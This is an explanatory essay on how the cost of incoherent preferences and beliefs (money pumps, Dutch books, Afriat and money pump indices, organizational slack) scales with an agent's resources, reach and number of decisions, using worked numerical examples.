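# How the cost of incoherence changes as an agent's resources and reach grow

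## What incoherence is and why resources might change its cost

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose, an agent is incoherent if its preferences or beliefs violate a consistency condition. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. It prefers one thing to another if it would take the first when it could have either, and it holds its beliefs with varying strength. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has incoherent preferences, which leave it with no best option among the three. An agent that thinks rain tomorrow is 60 percent likely and a dry day is also 60 percent likely has incoherent beliefs, because the probabilities add up to more than 100 percent.

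Incoherence matters in practice because an incoherent agent may make a series of choices that each look good to it and still end up worse off by its own standards. It is less obvious how much this should worry a billionaire, a large corporation or a powerful AI system than how much it should worry someone with ten dollars. The loss might be trivial compared with a larger agent's holdings, or a larger agent might run into such losses more often and lose more each time.

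### A money pump, swap by swap

An example with three fruits shows the mechanism. It follows *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and it would rather have any fruit than none. It starts with an apple and a dollar. A trader then offers it three swaps at a cent each.

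| Swap | The agent gives | The agent gets | The agent then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple and 1 cent | quince | quince and 99 cents |
| 2 | quince and 1 cent | pear | pear and 98 cents |
| 3 | pear and 1 cent | apple | apple and 97 cents |

The agent accepts every swap because getting a fruit it likes better is worth more to it than the cent it pays. After the third swap it has the apple it began with and three cents less. Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with what it had at the start and less money. Nothing in the agent's preferences stops the trader from repeating the cycle, and after 33 rounds the agent would own an apple and one cent.

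The agent's preferences so far concern only fruit, so they don't show whether it minds losing money. AI Impacts therefore supposes that money buys fruit, which means that when the agent loses money, it loses fruit and gets nothing in return.

The pump also works only if the agent judges each offer on its own. An agent that noticed the trades were leading back to where it started could keep its apple and walk away. The apple at the end must also be worth the same to the agent as the apple at the start. Someone who enjoys swapping, or who wants a quince at noon and a pear at one o'clock, has paid for what they wanted. AI Impacts notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with some set of values, namely values that rank that history above every other. An observer must therefore already have some idea of what an agent cares about to call it incoherent.

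Groups can fall into the same cycle even when every member is consistent. Suppose three people choose fruit by majority vote. The first ranks apple over pear over quince, the second ranks pear over quince over apple, and the third ranks quince over apple over pear. Two of the three prefer apple to pear, two prefer pear to quince, and two prefer quince to apple. The group therefore has the same preferences as the agent in the table, though none of its members does. This is one reason firms and states can be literally incoherent.

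### The four axioms

The fruit agent breaks one of a standard set of four rules. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences obey such a set behaves like an expected utility maximizer, meaning that an observer can describe its choices as maximizing the probability-weighted average of one consistent scale of value. For example, if such an agent values an apple at 10 points and getting nothing at 0, it values a coin toss for an apple at 5 and will trade the toss for anything it values above 5.

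Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it finds some gamble between A and C better than getting B for sure, and some other such gamble worse. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability, and C otherwise, to the same gamble with B in place of A.

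The fruit agent violates transitivity. It likes apple better than pear and pear better than quince, so it ought to like apple at least as much as quince, but it does not. Philosophers dispute whether an agent has to obey all four axioms to avoid such losses.

### Dutch books

Inconsistent beliefs expose an agent to a similar loss through betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. An agent that believes the statement to degree 0.6 should regard 60 cents as a fair price, and on the usual assumption it will buy or sell the ticket for that amount. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money whatever happens.

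*Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology, gives a small example. An agent believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51, so it pays 51 cents for a ticket on each. Each ticket pays $1 if it wins, and exactly one will win, so the agent spends $1.02 to receive $1. If both beliefs were 0.49, the agent would instead sell the two tickets to the bookmaker for 98 cents and then have to pay out $1. The agent loses two cents either way. If each ticket paid $1 million, the same mismatch would cost it $20,000.

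The general result covers three rules of probability. Every degree of belief must lie from 0 to 1. A statement that is true by logic alone must get exactly 1. When two statements exclude each other, the degree of belief that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their separate degrees. The encyclopedia's longer entry, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" and gives the theorem that, for any set of betting prices that breaks one of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no such set of bets exists if the prices obey the rules and the bets are suitably restricted, for example to a finite number. Bruno de Finetti had called degrees of belief that are open to a Dutch book "incoherent" in 1937.

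### Possible loss and actual loss

The theorem guarantees a loss to one side, but that side need not be the agent. If a bookmaker took the opposite side of each bet, the incoherent agent would be sure to gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech Book". The agent may also avoid a loss by never meeting a clever bookmaker or by refusing to bet with one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Even a willing bookmaker may not know enough to work out the bets, because in some cases they depend on a very complicated logical truth.

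Incoherence leads most directly to loss when an agent has to bet against an opponent who makes no mistakes and tries to win as much as possible. Inconsistent prices can then bankrupt the agent. Most real agents are usually in a milder situation, so "exploitation" should mean that another party actually uses an agent's incoherence for gain, not merely that it could.

An agent can also lose resources through self-cancelling effort, in which its own actions undo one another without anyone exploiting it. AI Impacts describes a company that goes through three chief executives who disagree about everything. One week the company is trying to expand into textiles, and the next it is trying to cut everything outside its central business. Much of the work can be wasted even if the executives aren't scheming against one another. Unlike losses to a bookmaker, these losses don't depend on someone finding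 the agent and understanding it.

### Resources, reach and stakes

An agent can be large or powerful in several ways, which affect these losses differently. Its resources are what it can spend or lose, such as money, computing power, staff or reserves. Its reach is the number and variety of decisions it makes, counterparties it deals with and places it acts in. A stake is the amount of resources a single decision puts at risk.

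An agent can gain resources without gaining reach. Imagine a foundation with a huge endowment that makes four grants a year, all in one city, to organizations its trustees have known for decades. Very few strangers can offer it a trade. A small travel agency, by contrast, might have a month's rent in the bank and a program that quotes prices to 100,000 customers a day. Any inconsistency in those prices is visible to all of them, and the agency has almost no money to cover a bad week. Doubling the endowment would not extend the foundation's reach, and the agency could extend its own by opening its website to a second country without gaining any resources. Stakes can also vary independently of resources and reach, since the foundation could split its money into thousands of small grants or put half of it into one.

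Katzenstein (2014), in *Karl Deutsch*, recalls that the political scientist Deutsch distinguished four dimensions of power. Weight is how far an actor can shift the probability of some class of outcomes. Scope is the set of activities its power affects, and domain is the territory or people under it. Range is the distance between the rewards it can give and the deprivations it can impose. Scope and domain come close to reach as used here. Weight and range have more to do with resources, though the match is loose. Deutsch was describing power over others, whereas cash reserves are useful even to an agent with no power over anyone.

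The effect of an agent's wealth also depends on whether the loss is fixed or proportional. A fixed loss is the same amount however much the agent owns. The three cents in the fruit example are a fixed loss, equal to 3 percent of a dollar but only 0.000003 percent of a million dollars. A proportional loss is a constant fraction of what the agent owns or stakes. If a trader charged one percent of the agent's whole wealth for each swap, being rich would be no protection, because a millionaire would lose the same share as someone with one dollar.

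### The claim that the strong can afford it

The idea that strength gives an actor more room for error is older than the debate about AI. Karl Deutsch put a version of it in *The nerves of government* (1963), which applied cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, to politics. He argued that power is partly the ability to get by without learning. Katzenstein explains that a powerful actor can put its output ahead of its intake, talking where others must listen and keeping its established routines where others must modify theirs. Such an actor can for a while make the world adjust to it.

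Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), a founding text of neorealism in international relations, that strong states have wider margins of safety. A weak state may not survive a flawed policy or a badly timed move, while a strong one can survive being inattentive and repeating a foolish policy. Organization researchers use a related concept, slack, for the resources an organization holds beyond what it needs to keep going.

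Neither Deutsch nor Waltz was writing about circular preferences, and applying their claims to incoherence takes an extra step because failing to learn is a different fault. The torpedo, one of Deutsch's images for a political system, follows a program fixed in advance and cannot change its goals. It learns nothing, yet it may be perfectly consistent even when it is heading for the wrong ship. But if a state's reserves can cover the losses from failing to learn, they can also cover the losses from policies that contradict one another, at least while those losses stay small relative to the reserves. In Katzenstein's account, Deutsch contrasted a politics of power, which does without learning, with a politics of growth through learning, so he did not mean the formula as praise for the powerful.

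Those who doubt that powerful agents can absorb the losses from incoherence have three main arguments. The argument from accumulation is that a loss too small to matter in one decision adds up over many. The argument from exposure is that an agent with greater reach deals with more parties in more settings, which gives others more chances to find its inconsistencies and profit from them. The argument from stakes is that an agent with more resources puts more of them at risk in a single decision, so it loses more each time the same inconsistency affects a choice. Another possibility is repair, in which an agent spends some of its resources removing an inconsistency or preventing it from affecting its choices.

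## How the cost is measured and how it can scale

### Finding a yardstick

To call incoherence costly, an observer needs a scale on which the agent ends up worse off. A consistent agent's own ranking of outcomes can serve as that scale, but the fruit agent has no consistent ranking. If it swaps its apple for a quince and stops there, it has gained, because it prefers quinces to apples. But it also prefers apples to pears and pears to quinces, so by that comparison it has dropped two steps. Its preferences support both conclusions and don't determine which is right. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, suggests thinking of such an agent as having separate decision criteria, which are rules for choosing between two options that need not add up to any ordering from better to worse.

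The usual solution is to measure the cost in something the agent always wants more of, such as money. The fruit agent finished with the same apple and three cents less, which is a loss however it ranks the fruit. The cost can also be measured in computing time or staff hours.

A resource reliably measures the cost of incoherence only if the agent could have had the same things for less of it. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives a case where this measure misleads. A shopper buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units each when both cost $2, spending $10 in all. Making the larger purchase at the lower prices and the smaller one at the higher prices would have cost $8. But the goods may be food for a holiday that falls when prices are high, in which case buying the larger amount in the other period would be no use to the shopper.

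### Three kinds of cost

An incoherent agent can end up with fewer resources through exploitation, self-cancelling effort and missed gains, which are savings or opportunities that a consistent agent would have taken. Exploitation moves resources to someone else, while self-cancelling effort uses them up without benefiting anyone. Besides the company with three chief executives, Grace describes two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat. They get less far in either direction than one of them would alone.

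A shopping example makes missed gains easier to see. In January, rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and a buyer takes 3 kilos of rice and 4 of beans for $11. In February the prices are reversed, and the buyer takes 4 kilos of rice and 3 of beans, again for $11. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost $10. By switching the months, the buyer could have bought the same two baskets for $20 instead of $22.

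The missing $2 could also go to an exploiter. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket in the month when it costs $10 and sell it in the month when the buyer pays $11. Lanier and colleagues prove that, in general, the most an ideal trader could extract without losing money in any round equals the least the buyer could be overspending under any consistent scale of value that adds up across purchases. A money pump calculation therefore gives the size of the loss even when there is no trader. In that case, the shops get the extra money without having exploited anyone on purpose.

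### Afriat's efficiency index

Economists most often measure this kind of inconsistency with an index that Sidney Afriat proposed in 1973, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026).

In January the buyer chose the January basket although the February basket was cheaper, so it seems to like the January basket better. In February it did the reverse, so its apparent preferences form a circle. The calculation then counts a purchase as a preference over another basket only if that basket cost less than some fraction e of what the buyer spent. With e at 0.95, the other basket's $10 price is below the $10.45 threshold, so the circle remains. With e at 10/11, or about 0.91, the threshold falls to $10 and the circle disappears. Afriat's index is the highest fraction at which no circle remains, so a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1 and this one scores about 0.91.

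Many researchers would describe a score of 0.91 as wasting 9 percent of the budget. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies the person could have got the same benefit for less money, and no single scale of benefit fits choices that go in a circle. Afriat himself seems to have seen this yardstick problem, since consumption has no measurable output comparable to a factory's.

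Polisson and Quah (2024) interpret the score more carefully in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. If a buyer scores 0.9, then on any consistent scale of value it could have made at least one purchase for about 10 percent less and been no worse off. On some such scale, it could not have saved much more than 10 percent on any purchase without ending up worse off. This interpretation is sound, but it describes the most wasteful purchase rather than the buyer's total loss.

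The difference matters for an agent that makes many decisions. Echenique imagines two shoppers with the same pair of conflicting tastes. Alice follows one taste in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8 on Afriat's index, which measures how deep an inconsistency goes but not how often it affects a choice. Each spends 10 units of money over the ten periods. By Lanier and colleagues' definition, an ideal trader could extract a total of 0.6 units from Alice and 3 from Bob.

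### The money pump index

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed an index that divides the total overspending around a circle by the total spent on the purchases in that circle. The rice and beans buyer overspends by $1 in each of the two months and spends $22 in all, so the index is 2/22, or about 9 percent. A restaurant that bought ten times as much of everything in the same pattern would overspend by $20 out of $220, so its index would still be about 9 percent, although its loss would be ten times larger.

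Here the money pump index matches Afriat's because the two months are mirror images, but the two indices generally differ. Echenique gives an example with two purchases costing 1 each, where the alternatives would have cost 0.5 and 0.8. Afriat's index is 0.8, usually read as 20 percent waste, because dropping the comparison with the smaller saving is enough to break the circle. Switching the purchases would cut the bill from 2 to 1.3, and this saving of 35 percent is the money pump index. Echenique and colleagues also construct a circle of three purchases in which Afriat's index is a perfect 1 and the money pump index is close to 100 percent.

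They applied the index to supermarket scanner data on 494 households in a large city in the American Midwest between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 periods of four weeks and looked for circles of two, three or four purchases. They found at least one circle in 396 households. For those households the index averaged about 6 percent, or roughly $12.80 on average food spending of $213 a month.

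The 6 percent index covers only the purchases in a circle, and circles were rare, so these families did not lose 6 percent of their food money. The median violating household had two inconsistent pairs out of a possible 325. If its spending was even and the pairs did not overlap, it overspent by about 1 percent of its food bill over the two years. The paper also describes the trader who collects the money as fictional.

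Even the 1 percent may overstate the inconsistency. The data record shelf prices, but some shoppers used coupons and so may have faced different prices. When Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of that size could explain the circles, they could not reject consistency for any household. They admit that the test tends to miss real violations, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of the observed variation in coupon discounts before the test rejected consistency in even about 5 percent of cases. Poorer households scored somewhat worse than richer ones, which bears on whether having more resources makes an agent more consistent.

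Another weakness of averaging over circles is that the average can rise when a buyer becomes more consistent. Lanier and colleagues describe a buyer with four circles worth $2, $1, $2 and $1, for an average of $1.50. A slight change to one purchase removes the two $1 circles, which makes the buyer more consistent but raises the average to $2. The average is also hard to compute. There are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles among 26 purchases, and Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed in a comment on the original paper that calculating the mean or median is impractical for large data sets. Lanier and colleagues' total is much easier to compute, because linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds it quickly. An exploiter with a full record of prices and purchases could thus compute its best plan with little trouble, though getting that record would be harder.

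### Rates of incoherence for beliefs

*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) similarly divides the loss that a Dutch book guarantees by the size of the bets, choosing the bets that make this ratio as large as possible.

Take the agent that thinks rain and a dry day are each 60 percent likely. It pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on each, spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so it is certain to lose 20 cents. The rate depends on how one measures the size of the bets:

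| The loss of 20 cents divided by | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| the most the agent could lose on each ticket, added up | $1.20 | 16.7% |
| the most the opponent could lose on each ticket, added up | $0.80 | 25% |
| the face value of the tickets | $2.00 | 10% |

The agent stakes $1.20, so the 16.7 percent rate is the relevant one for its own resources. When an agent buys $1 tickets on a set of outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and the prices add up to p dollars with p more than 1, this rate is (p − 1)/p. It is about 2 percent for the agent that paid 51 cents for each of two tickets, and it would be the same if the prices and payouts were both a million times larger. Schervish and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure how inconsistent the prices are, regardless of how much the opponent chooses to bet.

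Their most striking example is the common statistical habit of using a 5 percent test regardless of how precise the measurement is. A statistician must decide from one noisy measurement whether the true value is 0 or 1, with both kinds of error equally bad. The test keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting 0 at 5 percent. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, this is the best rule for someone who initially thinks 0 is about 76 percent likely. If the standard deviation is 2, it is the best rule for someone who starts at about 67 percent. Using the test in both cases is in effect betting on the same statement at two different prices, and an opponent can guarantee the statistician a loss of up to 8.3 percent of the stakes. A laboratory with a single instrument would never have this problem, which appears only when the same rule covers instruments of different quality. It is a small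 example of how greater reach can expose an inconsistency that was harmless before.

Philosophers have also proposed measuring incoherence by how far a set of beliefs is from the nearest coherent set. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares this approach with Dutch book losses. Distance may be a better measure of how irrational someone is, but it is less useful for working out what incoherence costs because it doesn't give an amount of money.

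### A formula for growth

All the indices based on losses are ratios. An agent that trades or bets ten times as much in the same inconsistent way keeps its score and loses ten times as much. The score alone therefore can't settle whether growth makes incoherence more or less serious. A piece of bookkeeping helps here. It is offered only as an aid to the comparison and comes from none of the works cited. If an agent has resources W, then

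**share of resources lost per period = n · s · e / W**

where n is the number of exposed decisions in the period, s is the average stake and e is the loss per unit staked. To keep the formula exact, e has to be the total loss divided by the total amount staked, so that large decisions count for more.

A decision is exposed to exploitation when a counterparty has noticed the inconsistency and can profit from it, to self-cancelling effort when another of the agent's actions can undo it, and to missed gains when a better option is available. Each kind of cost has its own n, s and e, and the total cost is the sum across the three kinds.

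Suppose that as the agent's resources W grow, n grows in proportion to W^a and s in proportion to W^b, while e falls in proportion to W^(−c). An exponent of 0 means that the quantity doesn't change as resources grow. If resources increase a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.5 changes the quantity by a factor of ten, and an exponent of 1 changes it by a factor of a hundred. The formula then gives a share lost that changes in proportion to W^(a + b − c − 1). The −1 comes from dividing the loss by W.

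If an agent with $1 million makes 100 exposed decisions a month, stakes $1,000 on each and loses two cents per dollar staked, it loses $2,000 a month, or 0.2 percent of its resources. The table gives three possibilities for the same agent with $100 million.

| Exponents | Exposed decisions | Average stake | Monthly loss | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0, c = 0 | 100 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 0.002% |
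| a = 0.5, b = 0.5, c = 0 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | 0.2% |
| a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $2,000,000 | 2% |

If all three exponents are zero, the agent gets richer but keeps making the same decisions at the same stakes, so its loss is fixed and the share falls as 1/W. If a and b add up to 1 and c is zero, the total amount staked grows in proportion to resources and the share stays constant, as with a proportional loss. If a is 1, b is 0.5 and c is still zero, the number of decisions grows in proportion to resources and the stakes of each decision also grow, so a hundredfold increase in resources makes the share ten times larger. Repair could offset this increase. If c were 0.5, the loss per dollar would drop from two cents to a fifth of a cent, and the share would return to 0.2 percent.

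The share can't grow indefinitely. In the last row of the table, the agent already stakes the equivalent of all its resources every month, which is possible only because it gets most of the money back and stakes it again. At $250 billion, the formula implies that the agent would lose everything within a month. It would have to change its behaviour or shrink long before then, so constant exponents can at best describe some range of sizes.

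The rest of the dispute concerns these exponents. The view that incoherence matters less and less to an agent as it grows richer implies that a + b is less than 1 + c. The arguments from accumulation and exposure support a large a, and the argument from stakes supports a large b. If greater resources make an agent more consistent, c is above zero.

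## How a large buffer absorbs losses

The case that incoherence matters less to a larger agent is simplest when the agent gets richer and everything else stays the same.

### Losses of a fixed size

Suppose an agent has no income and loses 1 on every exposed decision. If it makes 100 such decisions a month, a buffer of 1,000 lasts ten months and a buffer of 1,000,000 lasts about 833 years.

Income widens the gap. If both agents earn 0.4 percent a month on what they own, the richer one earns 4,000 in the first month and loses 100, so its wealth keeps growing. The poorer one earns 4, loses 100 and still goes broke in the eleventh month. At 25,000, a month's income exactly covers a month's losses. An agent that starts with more than that will never go broke from these losses as long as they stay fixed, which is one way to understand Waltz's claim about the margins of safety of strong states.

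The loss may also matter less to the richer agent. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that wealth W has a value of ln W and each doubling of wealth adds the same value. Losing an amount c then reduces value by ln W − ln(W − c), which is about c/W when c is small. Losing 1 reduces value by about 0.001 for the agent with 1,000 and about 0.000001 for the agent with 1,000,000. The relative gap is even wider for large losses. Losing 900 reduces value by about 2.3 for the poorer agent, far more than the 0.9 given by c/W, but by only 0.0009 for the richer one.

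This result depends on what the agent wants. If a charity buys vaccines at $1 a dose and cares equally about every dose, losing $900 means it buys 900 fewer doses, whether it started with $1,000 or $1 million. The richer charity is much less likely to close, but the loss is just as bad by its own standards. A large buffer therefore helps an agent survive losses of a fixed size, but it doesn't necessarily give the agent less reason to mind them.

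### How slack keeps conflicting goals apart

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March explained how a business can run for years without making its goals consistent. They treated the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) quotes their starting point: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not."

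At an imaginary furniture maker, the sales department wants every model in stock so that it can deliver promptly. The factory managers want to make one model for weeks at a time, because changing over the machines is expensive. The finance department wants the firm to hold as little stock as possible, so no production schedule satisfies all three.

The firm in Cyert and March's theory never settles the question. Its managers work on one goal until results are acceptable, then turn to another that is falling short. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, calls this sequential attention. In March the furniture maker gets complaints about late deliveries and adds more models to the schedule. In June it notices the cost of the changeovers and goes back to long runs. Each decision deals with a real problem, but nobody compares the two. The review cites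 Greve (2008) and others, who found that firms reacted to poor results on a less important goal only when they were doing well on a more important one.

Surplus makes this arrangement tolerable. Cyert and March defined slack as the difference between the resources a firm has and the payments it must make to hold the coalition together. Suppose the furniture maker takes in 120 and its members would stay for payments totaling 100. It can spend the other 20 on higher wages, higher dividends and a large warehouse. With the warehouse, the factory gets its long runs and the sales department gets its full range of models. The finance department puts up with the stock because profits are good. The surplus covers the cost of the departments' conflicting demands, so none of them has to give way.

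If revenue falls to 105, the firm can still pay everyone enough to stay, but it may have to sell the warehouse. If it does, the factory and the sales department will again want incompatible schedules. If revenue falls to 95, the firm can't make the minimum payments, so someone has to accept less or leave. The disagreement existed in good years too, but nobody had to resolve it. Pitelis (2007), in *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, quotes Cyert and March's remark that slack leads to "a muting of problems of scarcity". They thought that slack accumulates when the firm does well and is then available in an emergency, but that managers don't build it up for that purpose.

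Slack doesn't absorb every loss from the conflict. Gibbons notes Cyert and March's impression that most managers spend much more time managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world. Even a firm with plenty of cash loses that time. Firms also compensate coalition members partly with promises about policy. In Gibbons's example, the dean of a business school wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. Such a promise is easy to make, but it restricts later decisions and may contradict promises to other people.

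A firm may put its slack to other uses. Pitelis compares Cyert and March with the economist Edith Penrose, who argued that managers have a strong incentive to use spare resources because the firm is already paying for them. Pitelis expects firms to spend slack on keeping peace between their units when the units are hostile and outside competition is weak, and on innovation when the units get along and competition is intense. Two firms with the same surplus could therefore have very different protection against their own contradictions. Standard economic theory predicts no slack in equilibrium, so even a large firm may have little buffer in a very competitive market.

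### What studies of slack have measured

Researchers disagree about whether slack helps firms. Bradley et al. (2010), in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments*, describe two views. One is that slack makes a firm less efficient by allowing mismatches in its strategy and structure. The other is that slack helps people inside the firm cooperate, pays for experiments and cushions outside shocks. Studies have supported both. Some of the disagreement goes away when researchers add a squared term to the equation linking slack to performance, so that the fitted line can curve. More slack might then help a firm that has little and hurt one that already has a lot. *Content and process* cites George (2005) for a curved relationship between slack and performance, and Nohria and Gulati (1996) for a curved relationship between slack and innovation.

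If the first view is right, a large buffer may not make incoherence cheap, because a firm that can live with a contradiction has less reason to remove it. The firm may have more contradictions than a poorer one, or keep them longer, and so lose more in total even though it can easily bear each loss.

These studies don't show how much incoherence costs a rich firm, because they measure performance or innovation and don't count decisions that contradict one another. Slack is also hard to measure. *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981) pointed out that writers usually discussed slack without trying to measure it, and proposed measures that use financial data. *Modeling Organizational Slack* tested a new model on the financial data of 30 computer firms. Such data can show that a firm has spare cash, but not whether one of its decisions undid an earlier one. Success also produces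 slack, so a firm with large reserves may be doing well for the same reasons it has them.

A study by Obloj and Sengul (2020), which *Content and process* describes, comes closer to measuring losses from inconsistent goals. The more goals a firm pursued, the less likely it was to improve on any given one. This held for market share, costs and exports, but not for revenue and margins, which presumably conflict less with a firm's other goals. Efforts that cancel each other out would produce this pattern, but so would managers having less time for each goal. To test whether slack absorbs the losses, a researcher would have to check whether extra goals do less harm in firms with more slack.

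### Small errors near the best choice

The loss may also be so small that the agent hardly needs a buffer. In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen described behaviour as near-rational if it falls short of the best choice but leaves the agent only slightly worse off. Suppose a firm sets a price x and its profit is 100 − (x − 10)². Profit peaks at 100 when the price is 10.

| Error in x | x | Profit | Share of profit lost |
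|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 99.99 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 11 | 99 | 1% |
| 50% | 15 | 75 | 25% |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The profit curve is flat at its peak, so a small step away from the peak hardly changes profit. Near the rounded peak of any smooth curve, the loss grows roughly with the square of a small error, so an error ten times as large causes about a hundred times the loss. Economists call this a second-order loss.

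Akerlof and Yellen wanted to explain how firms can cause large swings in the economy by adjusting wages and prices slowly, even when the delay costs them almost nothing. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends their result to competitive markets, where behaviour that causes only second-order losses in profit can still cause first-order changes in output and employment, meaning changes proportional to the error. In the table, a firm that charges 1 percent too much loses 0.01 percent of its profit, but its customers pay the full 1 percent. An agent's mistakes can therefore harm others much more than they harm the agent.

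*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* reports a calculation by Fudenberg and Levine (1997) of how far people fall short of the best choice in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players lost an average of $0.99 per game compared with the best response to how others played, mostly because proposers miscalculated. These were errors of judgment, not circular preferences, but a loss of about 10 percent of the stake is substantial.

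Akerlof and Yellen's argument applies only to an agent that is near an optimum. At a price of 15, a further slip of 0.1 costs the firm 1.01, about a hundred times what the same slip costs at a price of 10. An agent with circular preferences need not be near an optimum, and the fruit agent doesn't have one.

Conflicting goals can also keep an organization far from the peak indefinitely. Suppose two executives take turns setting the price in the table's example, and one always chooses 4 while the other always chooses 16. The average price is 10, but profit is 64 in every period. The firm loses 36 percent of its possible profit, before counting the cost of changing the price, even though each executive may be acting consistently.

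Some incoherence comes from small errors, and the resulting loss depends on who chooses the options. Suppose a buyer overrates one option in each pair by 10 cents, and the true difference between the options is equally likely to be anything from $10 in favour of one to $10 in favour of the other. The error changes the buyer's choice only when the overrated option is worse by less than 10 cents, which happens in 0.5 percent of pairs. The average loss in those cases is 5 cents, so the buyer loses an average of 0.025 cents per choice. Doubling the error would quadruple this loss, as with the profit curve.

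Suppose a trader offers the same buyer three equally good items in a repeating cycle, and the buyer overrates each new item by 10 cents. The trader can charge nearly 10 cents for every swap, about 400 times the buyer's average loss from random pairs. Doubling the error only doubles the charge, so the loss is no longer second-order, because the trader has picked the choices that the error affects. Near-rationality is therefore a good reason to expect small losses from ordinary shopping, but a poor one when someone else selects the offers.

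### Boards and governments that can go in circles

Some successful institutions make decisions in ways that allow cycles. The philosopher Adam Bales gives two examples in an argument, summarized by the Global Priorities Institute, about whether advanced AI will have exploitable preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle even when every director is consistent, as with the three people choosing fruit. Democracies can also cycle when the governing party changes. One government might replace policy X with Y, the next might replace Y with Z, and a third might go back to X. The country would then have paid for three changes and ended up with its original policy.

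Companies and countries face strong competition, so if cycles were ruinous, we might expect voting to have disappeared there. Bales suggests that the losses may be small in practice, the benefits of voting may outweigh them, or both. He offers these examples only as suggestive evidence.

Survival doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose majority voting brings a company benefits worth 10, and the best alternative is worth 3 overall. Voting is the better choice whether cycles reduce its value by 1 or by 6. Competition may also be a weak test of the practice, because a company's rivals often have boards that vote too.

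Boards may also survive because cycles are rare. Three directors can rank three options, without ties, in 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If all combinations were equally likely, a cycle would occur about 5.6 percent of the time. Real directors don't rank options at random, and some kinds of disagreement can't produce a cycle. If three directors are choosing a budget, for instance, and each likes a proposal less the farther it is from their favourite figure, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking.

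Even when the rankings form a circle, a board can avoid going round it by dropping each defeated option, so that choosing among three options takes only two votes. In the fruit example, if the first vote is between apple and pear, the pear is eliminated and quince then beats apple. If the first vote is between pear and quince, apple wins. The group loses nothing by going in circles, but whoever sets the order of votes can decide the result. Boards that use such a rule may survive without any buffer against this kind of loss.

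For democracies, it seems more plausible that other benefits make up for the losses. New governments reverse old policies, and cancelling a predecessor's half-built project wastes money. But elections also let voters remove a bad government peacefully, which could outweigh a great deal of waste. Dictatorships have reversals too, since, as Bales notes, a dictator can change their mind or lose power to another dictator. The survival of democracies doesn't show how much the reversals cost. A more direct test would estimate this by comparing one country's spending in policy areas where the parties keep reversing each other with its spending in similar areas where they agree.

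## How losses add up over many decisions

A large buffer protects an agent far less when each loss is a fraction of what it owns. Suppose an investment fund's committee keeps cycling the whole portfolio through the same few strategies, and each move costs 0.1 percent of the portfolio in trading costs. A fund with $1 million pays $1,000 for each move, and a fund with $1 billion pays $1 million.

### Losing a fraction each time

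If an agent starts with W units of resources and loses a fraction f of what it has left at each decision, it has W(1 − f)ⁿ units after n decisions. It reaches 1 unit after ln W / −ln(1 − f) decisions. The table compares a loss of 0.1 percent per decision with a fixed loss of 1 unit per decision.

| Starting wealth | Decisions until a fixed loss of 1 leaves nothing | Decisions until a 0.1% loss leaves 1 |
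|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 6,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 13,800 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | about 20,700 |

A fortune of 1,000,000 lasts a thousand times as long as a fortune of 1,000 against the fixed loss, but only twice as long against the proportional one. The agent with 1,000 is better off with the proportional loss, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the agent gets poorer, but the agent with 1,000,000 starts by losing 1,000 at a time.

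Wealth halves every 693 decisions regardless of the starting amount, so how often an agent makes decisions can matter more than how much it starts with. At one decision a day, the agent with 1,000 lasts almost 19 years. An agent with 1,000,000 that makes ten decisions a day lasts less than four. In the growth formula, b is 1 here because the average stake rises in proportion to resources, so any increase in the number of exposed decisions raises the share lost per period.

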